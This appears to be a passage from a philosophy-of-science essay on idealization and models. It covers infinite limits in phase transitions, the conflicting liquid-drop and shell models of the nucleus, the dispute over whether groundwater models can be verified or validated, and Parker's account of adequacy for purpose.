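Butterfield and Bouatta adopt Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system, such as a kettle of water, undergoes a phase transition if the free energy of the corresponding infinite system has a singularity and the finite system is large enough. The phrase "large enough" is vague, as is the everyday word "boil".

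They also describe how a finite sample stops resembling an infinite system. The correlation length is roughly the distance over which the behavior of one spin is related to that of another, and it grows as a magnet approaches its critical point. While this length is much smaller than the sample, the sample behaves as if it were infinite. Once the two are comparable, peaks that had looked infinite turn out to be tall, narrow and finite. Michael Fisher, whom Norton quotes, says that experiments on small samples show this rounding of the peaks, which is hard to reconcile with a real singularity in the sample. Norton adds that establishing a true discontinuity in an ordinary piece of matter would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

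He is also suspicious of infinite systems in their own right. In an endless row of masses joined by springs, all at rest, Newton's laws allow the masses to start moving for no reason, because each mass can be driven by the next and there is no last mass whose motion needs a separate explanation. Such a row, unlike any finite one, violates both determinism and the conservation of energy. Physicists exclude these solutions by adding conditions, which they choose based on how finite systems behave.

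Renormalization explains why very different substances have the same exponents near their critical points, and Batterman's side regards it as the best evidence for the infinite system. A physicist divides the grid of spins into blocks, replaces each block with a single spin, perhaps by majority vote, and works out how strongly the new spins interact. If each block in a three-dimensional grid is two spins wide, a million spins become 125,000. Repeating this makes some features of the material fade and others grow, so two substances that differ only in the features that fade end up looking alike. Norton points out that each step requires a finite number of spins. The old and new descriptions must have the same partition function, but in an infinite system that function is zero or infinite, so the requirement doesn't constrain the new description. The critical point enters only as the limit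 of what happens to finite systems, which makes it an approximation in his sense.

Butterfield and Norton have the better argument on what to believe about the kettle. Palacios reaches a similar verdict even for continuous transitions, such as the one at a magnet's critical point, where physicists take two infinite limits. By 2010 Batterman himself had written that he had spoken "rather sloppily" of physical singularities, and that it was better to think of a qualitative change at a given scale. Batterman has a stronger case about explanation, since both his critics keep the limit as mathematics and nobody in this debate explains the shared exponents by listing the molecules in a kettle. But one can use the limit without believing that the kettle is infinite. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton (2012) treats the reversible processes of thermodynamics in the same way, as approximations of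 processes that take a very long but finite time.

### Whether false assumptions come out one at a time

Michael Strevens thinks a good idealization shows which factors make no difference to the thing being explained. Textbooks derive Boyle's law, that a gas at constant temperature has half the volume at twice the pressure, by assuming that the molecules never collide with each other. The molecules do collide, but on Strevens's account the assumption shows that the collisions don't matter to the law.

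Someone has to show that they don't, however, and the answer depends on the conditions. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores both the size of the molecules and the forces between them. Johannes van der Waals put them back with two constants, b for size and a for attraction:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, with the usual textbook constants, the two laws give pressures that differ by about 0.4 percent in a 25-litre vessel. In a 0.25-litre vessel, the ideal law gives about 100 bar and van der Waals's gives 62. The ideal law's two omissions, which barely affect the pressure in the large vessel, therefore change it a great deal in the small one.

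Angela Potochnik doubts that scientists generally check their idealizations like this, and calls idealization both rampant and unchecked. She argues that some false assumptions are permanent because they help scientists represent the causes they care about and nobody is trying to remove them. Collin Rice objects that in many models the false assumptions together distort the whole model, so a scientist cannot correct one and leave the others in place. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan add that scientists usually start from a simple model and seldom from a full description that they then simplify, so there is no list of simplifications to reverse.

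Rice's objection applies to some models of black holes, though not to the gas law or the heavy nucleus, where physicists corrected the assumptions one by one. Physicists first found exact solutions of Einstein's equations by assuming perfect symmetry, and the equations are so complicated that no one can simply relax the symmetry slightly and see what changes.

### Checking an idealization without undoing it

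Luo and Chua accept much of this criticism, but think it is aimed at the wrong kind of justification. Nobody could justify a model by restoring every detail of the world, because nobody has a complete description of the world. On their account, scientists justify an idealization by showing that the model is close enough, for their purposes, to something more realistic, which may itself contain idealizations. For example, van der Waals's equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it shows where the ideal gas law is safe to use. Luo and Chua do not ask anyone to stop using the simpler law.

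They describe three ways to do this. The strictest stays within one family of models. A physicist varies quantities, such as van der Waals's a and b, and shows that the results approach those of the simpler model as the quantities approach their ideal values. Luo and Chua count the replies to Batterman as an example. The physicist has to check the very quantity she will rely on, because, as Norton's ellipsoid shows, a shape can approach a cylinder while its ratio of surface area to volume does not approach the cylinder's. A real case comes from cosmology, where physicists often ignore the cosmological constant even though it makes empty space slightly curved. As the constant shrinks to zero, space becomes flat, but the energy jumps to its flat-space value instead of approaching it gradually.

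Where no such quantity is available, scientists can compare different families of models. The symmetrical models of black holes contained singularities, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite, and many physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced them. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities occur without the symmetry. Their theorems assumed that light can become trapped in a certain way, and in 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou showed how this happens under general conditions. This is strong support, but Penrose and Hawking also changed the meaning of "singularity" from infinite curvature to a path that ends after a finite length. Luo and Chua call the two notions continuous but admit that either can occur without the other. These results therefore give less support for infinite curvature in a real black hole than for paths that end.

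The comparison can also be between two fields. The energy of a gravitational wave is clearly defined only in a space that is flat at infinity, which real space is not. Gomes and Rovelli argued in 2024 that the definition works well enough at a large but finite distance from the source, for the same reasons that engineers can measure a radio wave's energy once the antenna is far enough from the transmitter.

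The last method is to track how far a model's results are from measurements as scientists refine the model. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit, and some astronomers began to doubt his law of gravity. Alexis Clairaut then carried the same calculation one step further and accounted for the missing half, so the error had come from the simplified calculation. The Ising model gained support more slowly. In experiments of the 1960s, one of the exponents that describe a fluid near its critical point was about 4.2. The older theories gave 3 and the Ising model gave 5.2, so the Ising model was closer by only 0.2, which would have been weak support on its own. The model gained its standing because later work brought the calculated and measured values closer together, for this exponent and for others.

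A model's fit with measurements is less persuasive if scientists adjusted the model until it fit. Luo and Chua reply that it is hard to keep improving a model's fit across many kinds of experiment, and that attempts to do so sometimes fail. Physicists added relativity and further quantum numbers to Bohr's model of the atom, for example, but discrepancies with experiment persisted, and many had given the model up even before Schrödinger published his equation. Physicists still use it as a first approximation to the energy levels of hydrogen, where they know how large its errors are.

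## Inconsistent models of the same system

Physicists who use Bohr's atom can check its errors against a better theory. The atomic nucleus is a harder case, because physicists use several models of it that contradict each other. Inglis (1969) explained in the Physics Today article *Nuclear models* that physicists cannot see a nucleus and that some of its properties look almost self-contradictory. They therefore use different models to bring out different properties.

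Three statements about such a pair of models all seem plausible:

- Both models are successful.
- A successful model describes its target correctly.
- The two models' descriptions contradict each other.

These statements cannot all be true, since a nucleus cannot have contradictory properties. Philosophers call this the problem of inconsistent models, and anyone who relies on both models has to reject or weaken one of the statements. Massimi (2018) points out in *Perspectival modeling* that it isn't enough to call each model partly true if the parts that are supposed to be true still conflict.

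### The nucleus as a drop

A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which physicists call nucleons. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid. It leads to a formula for the binding energy B, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into separate nucleons. For a nucleus with Z protons and A nucleons in all,

B = vA − sA^(2/3) − cZ²/A^(1/3) − a(A − 2Z)²/A + δ.

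In the volume term, vA, each nucleon adds the same amount of energy because it attracts only its near neighbours. Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours, so the surface term subtracts an amount proportional to the drop's area, which grows as A^(2/3). The third term accounts for the electrical repulsion between protons. It depends on the number of proton pairs, which grows roughly as Z², and on the drop's radius, which grows as A^(1/3).

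The last two terms have no counterpart in a drop of water. By Pauli's exclusion principle, no two protons and no two neutrons can occupy the same quantum state, so surplus neutrons must go into states of higher energy. The asymmetry term, a(A − 2Z)²/A, lowers the calculated binding energy to account for this. Nucleons of the same kind tend to pair up, so δ is positive if the numbers of protons and neutrons are both even, negative if both are odd, and zero otherwise.

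Physicists choose the constants to fit measured energies. One textbook set, in the energy unit MeV, is v = 15.75, s = 17.8, c = 0.711 and a = 23.7, with δ equal to 11.18/√A, zero or −11.18/√A. For iron-56, which has 26 protons, the formula gives

882.0 − 260.5 − 125.6 − 6.8 + 1.5 = 490.6 MeV,

and the measured value is 492.3. A handful of constants gives similar accuracy for most of the more than two thousand nuclei whose masses physicists have measured, so the agreement is not just a product of the fitting.

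The formula also shows why splitting a heavy nucleus releases energy. If uranium-236 splits into equal halves, the surface energy rises by 26 percent, or about 177 MeV, but the electrical energy falls by 37 percent, or about 360 MeV. The difference, about 183 MeV, is close to the roughly 200 MeV that fission releases. The drop model also helps explain alpha decay, according to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, and can represent the vibrations of a nucleus, according to EBSCO.

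### The nucleus as a set of shells

Nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. The drop formula has no term for these "magic numbers". Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, both magic numbers. The formula gives it a binding energy of 1,624 MeV, but the measured value is 1,636. That error is under 1 percent, but the formula is off by a much larger percentage for the energy needed to remove a single neutron. Removing one from lead-208 takes 7.4 MeV, while removing one from lead-209, which has one neutron more than the magic number, takes only 3.9. The formula gives 6.9 and 5.2, so it predicts only about half of the decrease.

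The shell model of Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen explains the magic numbers. In its simplest form, each nucleon moves in an average potential well that all the nucleons produce together, rather than interacting with the others individually. Quantum mechanics allows it only certain energies. If the well is a smooth bowl (a harmonic oscillator), the first six energy levels hold 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 nucleons of one kind. The levels are therefore full at totals of 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112, and only the first three of these totals match the magic numbers.

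Goeppert Mayer and Jensen found the remaining numbers by assuming that a nucleon's energy depends strongly on whether its spin points the same way as its orbital motion. If it does, the energy is lower, and the effect is largest for the nucleons with the most orbital angular momentum. This moves groups of 8, 10, 12 and 14 places down from the fourth, fifth, sixth and seventh levels. The shells are now full at

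20 + 8 = 28,  40 + 10 = 50,  70 + 12 = 82,  112 + 14 = 126.

Physicists also use quantum models of this kind for the spins, magnetic moments and gamma decay of individual nuclei. According to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, a classical liquid-drop model cannot explain these properties.

The two models agree on much, including the number of nucleons and the roughly constant density inside a nucleus, but they conflict over how the nucleons move. In a classical liquid, a particle collides with its neighbours almost at once and has no orbit of its own. In the shell model, a nucleon can cross the whole nucleus without a collision. Pauli's principle allows this despite the strong forces between nucleons. A collision would have to knock both nucleons into empty states, but in a nucleus at its lowest energy the nearby states are mostly full.

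### Does each model have its own truth?

An instrumentalist treats both models as devices for calculation and believes neither description. On this view, a model's success doesn't indicate that it is correct, and the contradiction disappears. But a physicist who wants to use the drop formula for an element nobody has made yet needs a reason to expect it to work there, and past success is a weak reason without an explanation of why the formula has worked.

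Ronald Giere hoped to keep more of the models' content. His perspectivism starts from vision and scientific instruments. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure and a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity, so each gives a partial picture of a real brain. Giere thought that scientific models were selective in the same way, and that scientists can claim truth only relative to a perspective.

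The scans are an easy case, because a brain can have both the structure on one scan and the activity on the other. Margaret Morrison used the atomic nucleus to show that selectivity isn't enough. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* recounts, she counted more than two dozen nuclear models, most of them incompatible with each other. A perspectivist would say that the nucleus is a classical object from the perspective of the drop model and a quantum object from that of the shell model. But physicists know that it is a quantum object, so the classical description is false from any perspective, however useful it may be. They can't simply declare the shell model true either, because although it treats the nucleus as a quantum object, it fails to predict some of what nuclei do. Morrison concluded that in this case perspectivism is "simply a re-branded version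 of instrumentalism".

One reply on Giere's behalf, given in the encyclopedia, is that Morrison assumes the nucleus has definite properties apart from any model, which Giere would probably deny. This reply creates a serious difficulty for perspectivists, because if there is no fact about how nucleons move except relative to a model, it is hard to see why the drop model should fail at exactly the magic numbers.

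Massimi disputes a different assumption. She argues that the contradiction arises only if each model ascribes essential properties to the nucleus, through a one-to-one mapping between the model's features and actual or fictional states of affairs, and that realists need not interpret models so strictly. In her account, scientists use "perspectival models" to explore what is possible, and these models can contribute to knowledge even by ruling possibilities out. Her examples come from the search for new particles at CERN.

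This suits a particle that may not exist, since rival models of it can describe rival possibilities. But lead nuclei do exist, and the claim that their nucleons collide constantly contradicts the claim that they rarely collide, whether or not either describes an essential property. A referee raised much the same objection. Massimi answered that the claims conflict only if the models are supposed to represent accurately, and that a fictionalist, who treats the models as make-believe, avoids the conflict but gives up realism. A forecaster of nuclear masses would still want to know which claims to believe. Potochnik reports that Massimi, in her later book, likened the shell model to a point of view that gives priority to some features for the study of isotopes. That explains why a model leaves out other features, but not why two models disagree about the same one.

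### Dispositions and shared content

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, denies that the descriptions conflict. He rejects both the perspectivist claim that facts independent of any perspective are beyond our reach and the stronger claim that there are no such facts. Salt, for example, dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. These behaviors are consistent because salt has a disposition to dissolve that shows itself only in some circumstances, and it is a fact from every perspective that salt has this disposition. Successful models that seem to conflict may likewise describe how one thing behaves in different circumstances. Alexander Rueger had earlier made a similar proposal, in which the models ascribe relational properties to the target.

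On this reading, a nucleus is disposed to stretch and split like a drop when it absorbs enough energy, and to show the spin of a single outer nucleon when a physicist measures it at rest. Both statements can be true because they describe different circumstances. But the drop formula and the shell model both apply to the binding energy of undisturbed lead-208, and they give conflicting explanations of it. Chakravartty counts the question and the accuracy it requires as part of the circumstances, so the circumstances still differ when one physicist asks how binding energy varies across all nuclei and another asks why lead-208 exceeds the trend by 12 MeV. This preserves what the models imply about behaviour, but not the claim that the nucleus is a classical fluid, which Chakravartty's argument gives no reason to keep.

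A partial realist would believe only the assumptions that account for a model's success. The liquid drop model's volume and surface terms require short-range forces and a nearly constant density, both of which a nucleus with shells can have. They do not require constant collisions. The measured energies are therefore about as probable if nucleons move in orbits as if they collide constantly, so by the likelihood ratio the energies hardly support constant collisions. They do support what the two models share.

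The weakness of partial realism is that it relies on hindsight. In the 1930s Niels Bohr thought that nucleons interact too strongly to have individual orbits, and their collisions seemed to be part of why the liquid drop model worked. *Models of the Nucleus: Incompatible Things, Compatible Processes* offers the rule that experiments alone support inferences to processes, while inferences to things need further premises that experiments cannot supply. Under this rule, we would discard the fluid and keep fission. It is less clear how the rule applies to the nucleons' motion, since colliding and orbiting are both processes.

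Partial realism still explains the nuclear case best. It accounts for why the liquid-drop formula fits the general trend and why it fails at the magic numbers, without requiring belief in a contradiction.

### Why nobody should simply add the models together

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Let P be the statement that nucleons in lead-208 collide constantly. Someone who accepts P must also accept "P, or the Moon is made of lead". If she accepts not-P as well, she can rule out P and conclude that the Moon is made of lead.

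The same thing can happen in a calculation. Suppose a physicist accepts both 1,624 MeV, from the drop formula, and 1,636 MeV, from a more detailed calculation, as the exact binding energy of lead-208. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 12 = 0. Dividing by 12 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying that by any number makes that number zero too. Nobody reasons like this, but scientists do resolve inconsistencies without mentioning it. Eisenberg (2012), in *Inconsistent models are dangerous*, warns that different scientists may resolve them differently, often unconsciously, and so get different results from what seems to be the same model.

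In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. Such a logic would block the proof about the Moon, but a physicist would still have two binding energies for lead. In their review of Morrison's 2015 book *Reconstructing Reality*, Reutlinger and Hartmann quote her view that neither paraconsistent logic nor perspectivism can solve "what is essentially a scientific problem of theoretical consistency and coherence".

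Users of inconsistent models can still keep them apart by stating what each is for. They can then also ask whether each model suits its purpose. In *Models and scientific representations or who is afraid of inconsistency?*, Frisch (2014) argues that inconsistent assumptions are not an insurmountable obstacle once we make the user's role explicit in both building and applying a model. A user of the drop formula, for example, might specify that it is for the general trend of binding energies, to within about 1 percent, in nuclei of more than about twenty nucleons. Helium-4 falls outside that domain, and the formula gives it a binding energy of 22 MeV, compared with the measured 28.3 MeV.

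Physicists can even use both models in one calculation if each supplies a different part of the result. In 1967 Vilen Strutinsky took the smooth part of a nucleus's energy from the drop model and added only the amount by which the shell model's energy departs from its own smooth average. He never used both models for the same part of the energy, so no contradiction entered the sum. The method helps explain why uranium usually splits into unequal pieces, although the drop formula alone favours equal halves.

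### Water as a continuum and as molecules

Water seems to present the same problem. Chakravartty notes that scientists model it as a continuous, incompressible medium to explain waves, but as a collection of particles in thermal motion to explain how dye spreads through it. Water cannot be both continuous and made of separate molecules.

For water, physicists know how the continuum description approximates the molecular one. A cube of water one micrometre across contains about 33 billion molecules. Molecules entering and leaving change this total by only a tiny fraction, so the cube has a steady density and average velocity. The continuum equations describe how these averages change. A cube one nanometre across contains only about 33 molecules, so the averages fluctuate noticeably and the equations become unreliable. The most rigorous derivations of the continuum equations from molecular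 motion are for dilute gases, but physicists also know the scale below which the equations fail for liquids. An engineer can therefore model the water in a harbour as a continuum while accepting that it is made of molecules.

Rueger (2016), in *Perspectival realism and incompatible models*, argues that models are reconciled by relations of this kind, typically limits, rather than by the general claim that knowledge is perspectival. Scientific realists have long appealed to the same relations, so he doubts that perspectivism has a clear advantage here.

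The nucleus has no equally simple limit. In larger nuclei, shell effects are smaller relative to the total binding energy, so the drop formula's percentage error tends to shrink, but the nucleons still do not move like the molecules of a classical liquid. In Norton's terms, the formula is a good approximation to the energies of real nuclei, and a physicist can use it without the idealization of a classical drop.

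## Whether models of open systems can be verified or validated

Physicists can check the drop formula against the measured energies of more than two thousand nuclei. People who model the groundwater under a proposed nuclear waste repository have no comparable check, because they have measurements from some wells and want to predict where the water will carry radioactive material over thousands of years. Regulators may still have a legal duty to show that such a model is trustworthy. By the early 1990s modellers often reported that they had "verified" or "validated" their models, especially in work on the repository planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, and that agreement with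 observations can confirm one only partially.

### The argument of 1994

To verify a model, in their sense, is to establish that it is true. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can demonstrate that a claim is true only in a closed system, where they have established every component independently and know it to be correct.
2. Models of natural systems are not closed, because modellers have incomplete knowledge of the input parameters.
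3. The data also depend on inferences and assumptions, which may be wrong.
4. If a prediction fails, the failure alone does not show which assumption was at fault.
5. If a prediction succeeds, a different model might have given the same result.
6. A correct prediction therefore does not entail that the model is true, and nobody can verify the model.

Their example of an open system is the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the author is out because her mother has died, and they conclude that the statement was incomplete rather than false. They also express the point as a law of logic, that when p entails q, the truth of p guarantees q only in a closed system. This can't be right as stated, because if p entails q, then q is true whenever p is, in any system. The example shows that rain never entailed staying at home. The statement had an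 unspoken condition, that nothing more important would come up, and nobody could list everything that would count as more important. Mathematicians avoid this difficulty because they set all their assumptions themselves.

A groundwater model divides the ground into a grid of cells, which may be metres or kilometres wide, and needs a value for how easily water moves through each one. Geologists usually measure this on a much smaller scale, and they generally don't know how the small-scale values combine into one for the whole cell. Drilling many more holes might change the flow they are trying to measure. Oreskes and colleagues remark that perfect knowledge would mean mining out the region. The data also bring in assumptions. For example, many models of reactions between water and rock assume that the minerals have reached equilibrium with the water, although many rocks contain evidence that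 they have not.

If a groundwater model predicts a water level one metre too high in a well, its values for the conductivity of the ground, the rainfall or the depth of the bedrock may be wrong, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Philosophers associate this problem with Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. Modellers typically adjust the model until it fits, but a good fit doesn't prove the model true. Inferring truth from fit is the mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. For example, if an author stays home whenever it rains, finding her at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because she may have stayed in on a sunny day to finish a paper.

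### Two aquifers with the same water levels

A simple aquifer shows how two different models can fit the same data. Imagine a ridge and a river that runs parallel to it, 1,000 metres away, with sandy ground between them on top of flat, watertight rock. Rain soaks down to the water table and flows underground to the river. The recharge, W, is the depth of water that reaches the water table each year, and the hydraulic conductivity, K, measures how easily water moves through the sand. All the water that soaks in between the ridge and a point at distance x has to flow past that point, through a layer of thickness h. Darcy's law makes this flow proportional to K and to the slope of the water table, so

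W x = −K h (dh/dx).

If the river is at a distance L and its surface is at a height H above the rock, integration gives

h² = H² + (W/K)(L² − x²).

The water level therefore depends on recharge and conductivity only through their ratio. Suppose H is 20 metres. One modeller uses a recharge of 0.2 metres a year and a conductivity of 2,000 metres a year, and another doubles both. Both models predict a water table 22.4 metres above the rock at the ridge and the same level in every well between the ridge and the river, so measuring water levels in more wells could not distinguish them.

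Now suppose that someone spills a chemical halfway to the river and that it moves with the water. The water's speed is Wx/(nh), where n is the fraction of the ground's volume that the water can flow through. With n at 0.25, the chemical takes

t = (n/W) ∫ (h/x) dx, from x = L/2 to x = L,

to reach the river. This is about 18 years for the first modeller and 9 for the second, because twice as much water is passing through the same space. If the first modeller is right, the second has made two errors that cancel exactly in the water levels and not at all in the travel time. Oreskes and colleagues warn about such cancellation, which modellers often have no way to detect.

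*Ground-water models cannot be validated* (Konikow and Bredehoeft, 1992) uses case histories, including one of the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, to show that calibration does not produce a unique solution. Kumar (2026) asked an online forum for help calibrating a model in *Request for Assistance with PEST++ Identifiability and Parameter Bound Issues*, and Richard Winston replied that water levels alone can give at best the ratio of recharge to conductivity.

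Groundwater ages, which tracers in the water can reveal, can remove some of the ambiguity left by water levels because they depend on how fast the water moves. The Groundwater Project's *Calibrating Groundwater Models* describes a model of the Locust Grove catchment whose builders took a recharge of 457 millimetres a year and a conductivity of 30.5 metres a day from previous studies. These values were consistent with the observed water levels, but the builders had not yet used groundwater ages. Measuring conductivity directly also helps, but may take many measurements. *Estimability of recharge through groundwater model calibration* reports a test in which researchers treated a detailed model of a basin in South Australia as if it were the real aquifer, so they knew the true recharge. They needed more than 100 conductivity values across 129 square kilometres to estimate the average recharge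 to within 10 percent.

### What people mean by the two words

Engineers usually use "verification" to mean only checking that a program solves its equations correctly, for example by comparing its output with an exact solution such as the formula for h above. Oreskes and colleagues would rather call this benchmarking, because agreement between a program and a formula is not evidence that either matches the ground. They add that people write such programs mainly for problems that have no exact solution.

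In computer science, verification means proving that a program meets a specification. Oreskes and colleagues accept that an algorithm can be verified in this way because it belongs to a closed mathematical system, though they note that the term has caused fierce disputes in computer science too. Even if the second modeller's program met its specification and solved its equations exactly, the chemical could still take 18 years instead of 9.

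"Validation" has even more meanings. Rykiel (1996) found in *Testing ecological models* that some ecologists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues reserve the word for establishing legitimacy, and call a model valid if it is internally consistent and has no detectable flaws. They think a general program for groundwater flow might be valid in this sense, but its results for a particular site might not be, because they also depend on the site's data. By contrast, the US Department of Energy required a validated model to reflect how the real world behaves, and the International Atomic Energy Agency required it to represent the actual processes well. Oreskes and colleagues say nobody could establish that a model meets either requirement, even in theory.

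Other definitions concern how well a model performs. Andréassian's history of the dispute, *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (2023), quotes Refsgaard and Knudsen, who consider a model of a particular site validated if its predictions stay within acceptable errors outside the calibration period. For Rykiel, a model is validated if it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, which is separate from testing the theory behind it. The ecologist Hal Caswell had drawn a similar distinction in 1976, pointing out that scientists could validate a model as a predictor while refuting it as a theory.

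### Engineering confidence

Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues had already answered Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. They wrote that they would be satisfied with "engineering confidence" and did not want certainty. Nobody seriously expects to refute the conservation of mass, and Darcy's law works in a huge number of cases. The uncertainty that remains is in the aquifer's geometry and the values of its parameters. Hydrogeologists should therefore test a model's predictions against data left out of the calibration, and a good result gives them more confidence in the model.

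Many modellers in other fields use the words in a similar way. A climate modeller writing at RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, explains that validating a model means showing that it is good enough to be useful, since it cannot be proved true. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, hold that engineers can verify programs and their solutions with high confidence, and that validating the mathematical model is the bottleneck.

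The reply succeeds against the claim that validation is impossible. If "validated" means that a model predicts water levels at a site to within half a metre in ordinary years, people can collect good evidence for it, and they don't need a proof. But the two aquifer models both conserve mass and satisfy Darcy's law exactly, so we can't use these principles to choose between 18 years and 9. New water levels won't help either while conditions stay the same, even if both modellers left them out of the calibration. Both models would pass the test de Marsily asked for, and one of them would still be wrong about the chemical by a factor of two.

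The record of long-range predictions is also poor. Some hydrologists have done post-audits, in which they compare a calibrated model's predictions with what happened years later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such studies in which no model had predicted accurately, usually because the modellers had misconceived the system or failed to anticipate a change in it. Five cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that a good fit to past data is a weak guarantee of accurate prediction. Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed with de Marsily that post-audits were useful.

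Defining validation by intended use leaves open who sets the standard. A group planning the assessment of Yucca Mountain proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this assumes the regulations are adequate. They also quote a hydrologist's suggestion that, if the data are too uncertain for a model to meet a performance criterion, people may have to change the criterion to something more plausible but still acceptable. A regulator told only that the model passed would not know that someone had changed the criterion.

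Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, argue that the word "validated" suggests to the public that a model is correct, whatever definitions or caveats modellers attach to it. The US Geological Survey agreed, and in its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) the acting head of the ground-water office asked staff to use terms such as "history matching" and "model evaluation" instead, while conceding that changing the words does not change how much confidence a model deserves.

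### What openness adds

Oreskes and colleagues extend their reasoning well beyond the earth sciences, concluding that "we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind". If so, being unverifiable is no special reason to distrust a groundwater model, since nobody can verify that the Earth goes round the Sun either.

Underdetermination can also be temporary. Geologists once thought that land bridges and continental drift explained the similar animals of Africa and South America equally well, but they accepted plate tectonics after finding other evidence. The two aquifer models agree on water levels but disagree on the age of the water, so dating the water could help scientists choose between them. Oreskes and colleagues write that scientists can choose between empirically equivalent models only on other grounds, such as simplicity or politics, but that would follow only if the models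 agreed on every possible observation.

Openness makes the further evidence harder to get. In a laboratory, someone can pack sand into a tube, push a measured flow of water through it and calculate the conductivity from the drop in pressure. She controls the recharge, so she can't confuse its effect with that of the conductivity. In the field, she can pump water from a well and learn about the ground nearby, but the ground further away may be different. She may therefore need years to decide between two models that she could tell apart in an afternoon in the laboratory.

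The word "open" covers two difficulties. The first is that modellers may not know everything that is in the system, which could be true even of a sealed flask. The second is that outside influences can change the system after the modellers have studied it. Farmers may drill new wells, or the climate may become drier, and some geological change is almost certain over the life of a nuclear waste repository. Both difficulties are slight when predicting next month's water level in a well that people have monitored for decades, and severe when predicting the path of a contaminant over ten thousand years. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, this difference matters more than the general claim that models of open systems can't be verified, which obscures it.

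### What a good fit confirms

Oreskes and her co-authors suggested that modellers speak of confirmation instead of verification or validation. They argued that as a model's successful predictions grow in number and variety, the conception behind it becomes less likely to be flawed. Parker's objection to confirming models applies even to this weaker claim, because modellers already know that the conception is flawed. For example, Darcy's law gives an average flow that never matches the actual movement of water through the pores.

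Parker also worries that people will treat a model's success on one output as support for its other outputs, which could happen with the spill. Suppose a regulator considers the two models' predictions, 18 years and 9 years, equally likely. The observed water levels are as probable on one model as on the other, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds should stay even. If a consultant tells her that measurements from forty wells have confirmed the first model, she will probably become more confident in 18 years, though the measurements give her no reason to. But if a measurement of the water's age were six times as probable on the first model as on the second, her probability for 18 years should rise from 50 to about 86 percent.

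This objection applies to saying that observations confirm the model, but not to saying that they confirm particular claims made with it. Oreskes and colleagues come close to Parker's position when they ask modellers to state the limits of a model's correspondence to the world. Either aquifer model is adequate for deciding how deep to dig a cellar near the ridge, because both give the same water table. But until someone dates the water, neither is adequate for telling a town downstream whether the chemical will be in its river in ten years.

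## Adequacy for purpose

Rykiel and other ecologists had long judged models by their intended use, but Parker found that supporters of this approach had said little about what "adequate for a purpose" means. In *Model Evaluation* she supplies definitions. A purpose is a goal. Even when the goal is practical, such as protecting a coast, people usually use the model to help them predict, explain or teach something. People often state their goals vaguely, so an evaluator must first settle what would count as success. "Predicting the surge" could mean predicting its height to within 20 centimetres, or only whether the water will pass a danger mark.

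### One use and a kind of use

Parker defines two sorts of adequacy:

- A model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance of use if and only if using it in that instance results in the user achieving the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if and only if, in uses of that type, the user is very likely to achieve the purpose.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if she would often reach the wrong conclusion when using it in a similar way to explain other climate changes.

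The surge model's developers want the second sort of adequacy. The type of use includes the hurricane center's forecasters, the procedure they follow, and ordinary circumstances, in which their computers have power and the climate is like today's. The model is adequate if forecasters who follow that procedure in those circumstances are very likely to be right about the danger levels. The required probability depends on how much success matters. Since the definition concerns what would happen in such uses, a model could be adequate even if nobody ever used it.

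Fitness comes in degrees, unlike adequacy. Parker ranks possible achievements from the least a user would accept to the most the user could want. A harbour master might accept a prediction of the peak to within 50 centimetres, prefer one within 30 and ideally want one within 10. If forecasters are very likely to get within 30 centimetres with one model but only within 50 with another, both models are adequate for the harbour master's minimum purpose, but the first is fitter.

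### The problem space

According to *Model Evaluation*, a model has to suit the target, user, methodology, circumstances and purpose jointly. Parker calls these the dimensions of a problem space, in which the model has to be a solution. A teacher's tabletop model may fail because vibrations in the building disturb it. A set of equations may be very accurate but have so many terms that its users cannot find the explanation among them.

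Her third example concerns prediction. An idealization in a computer model amplifies the errors that scientists commonly make when they estimate the initial conditions from data. The same model might succeed if they estimated those conditions in another way. To see how this works, imagine two surge programs. One contains an idealization that multiplies any error in the starting water level by four, but it makes no other errors worth mentioning. The other passes on an error in the starting level unchanged and adds up to 15 centimetres of its own. The largest errors in the predicted peak are then:

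| Error in starting level | Amplifying program | Other program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 40 cm | 25 cm |
| 2 cm | 8 cm | 17 cm |

If the harbour can tolerate an error of 30 centimetres, only the second program is adequate when forecasters rely on poor gauges. With better gauges, both programs are adequate and the amplifying one is fitter for the purpose, even though the code of both is unchanged.

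One might object that this blames a program for the faults of the gauges. Parker replies that the verdict covers only those uses, and that forecasters who are stuck with poor gauges for now need to know whether they can succeed with them. On her view, they can still conclude that they should keep the program and buy better gauges.

### Testing the hypothesis

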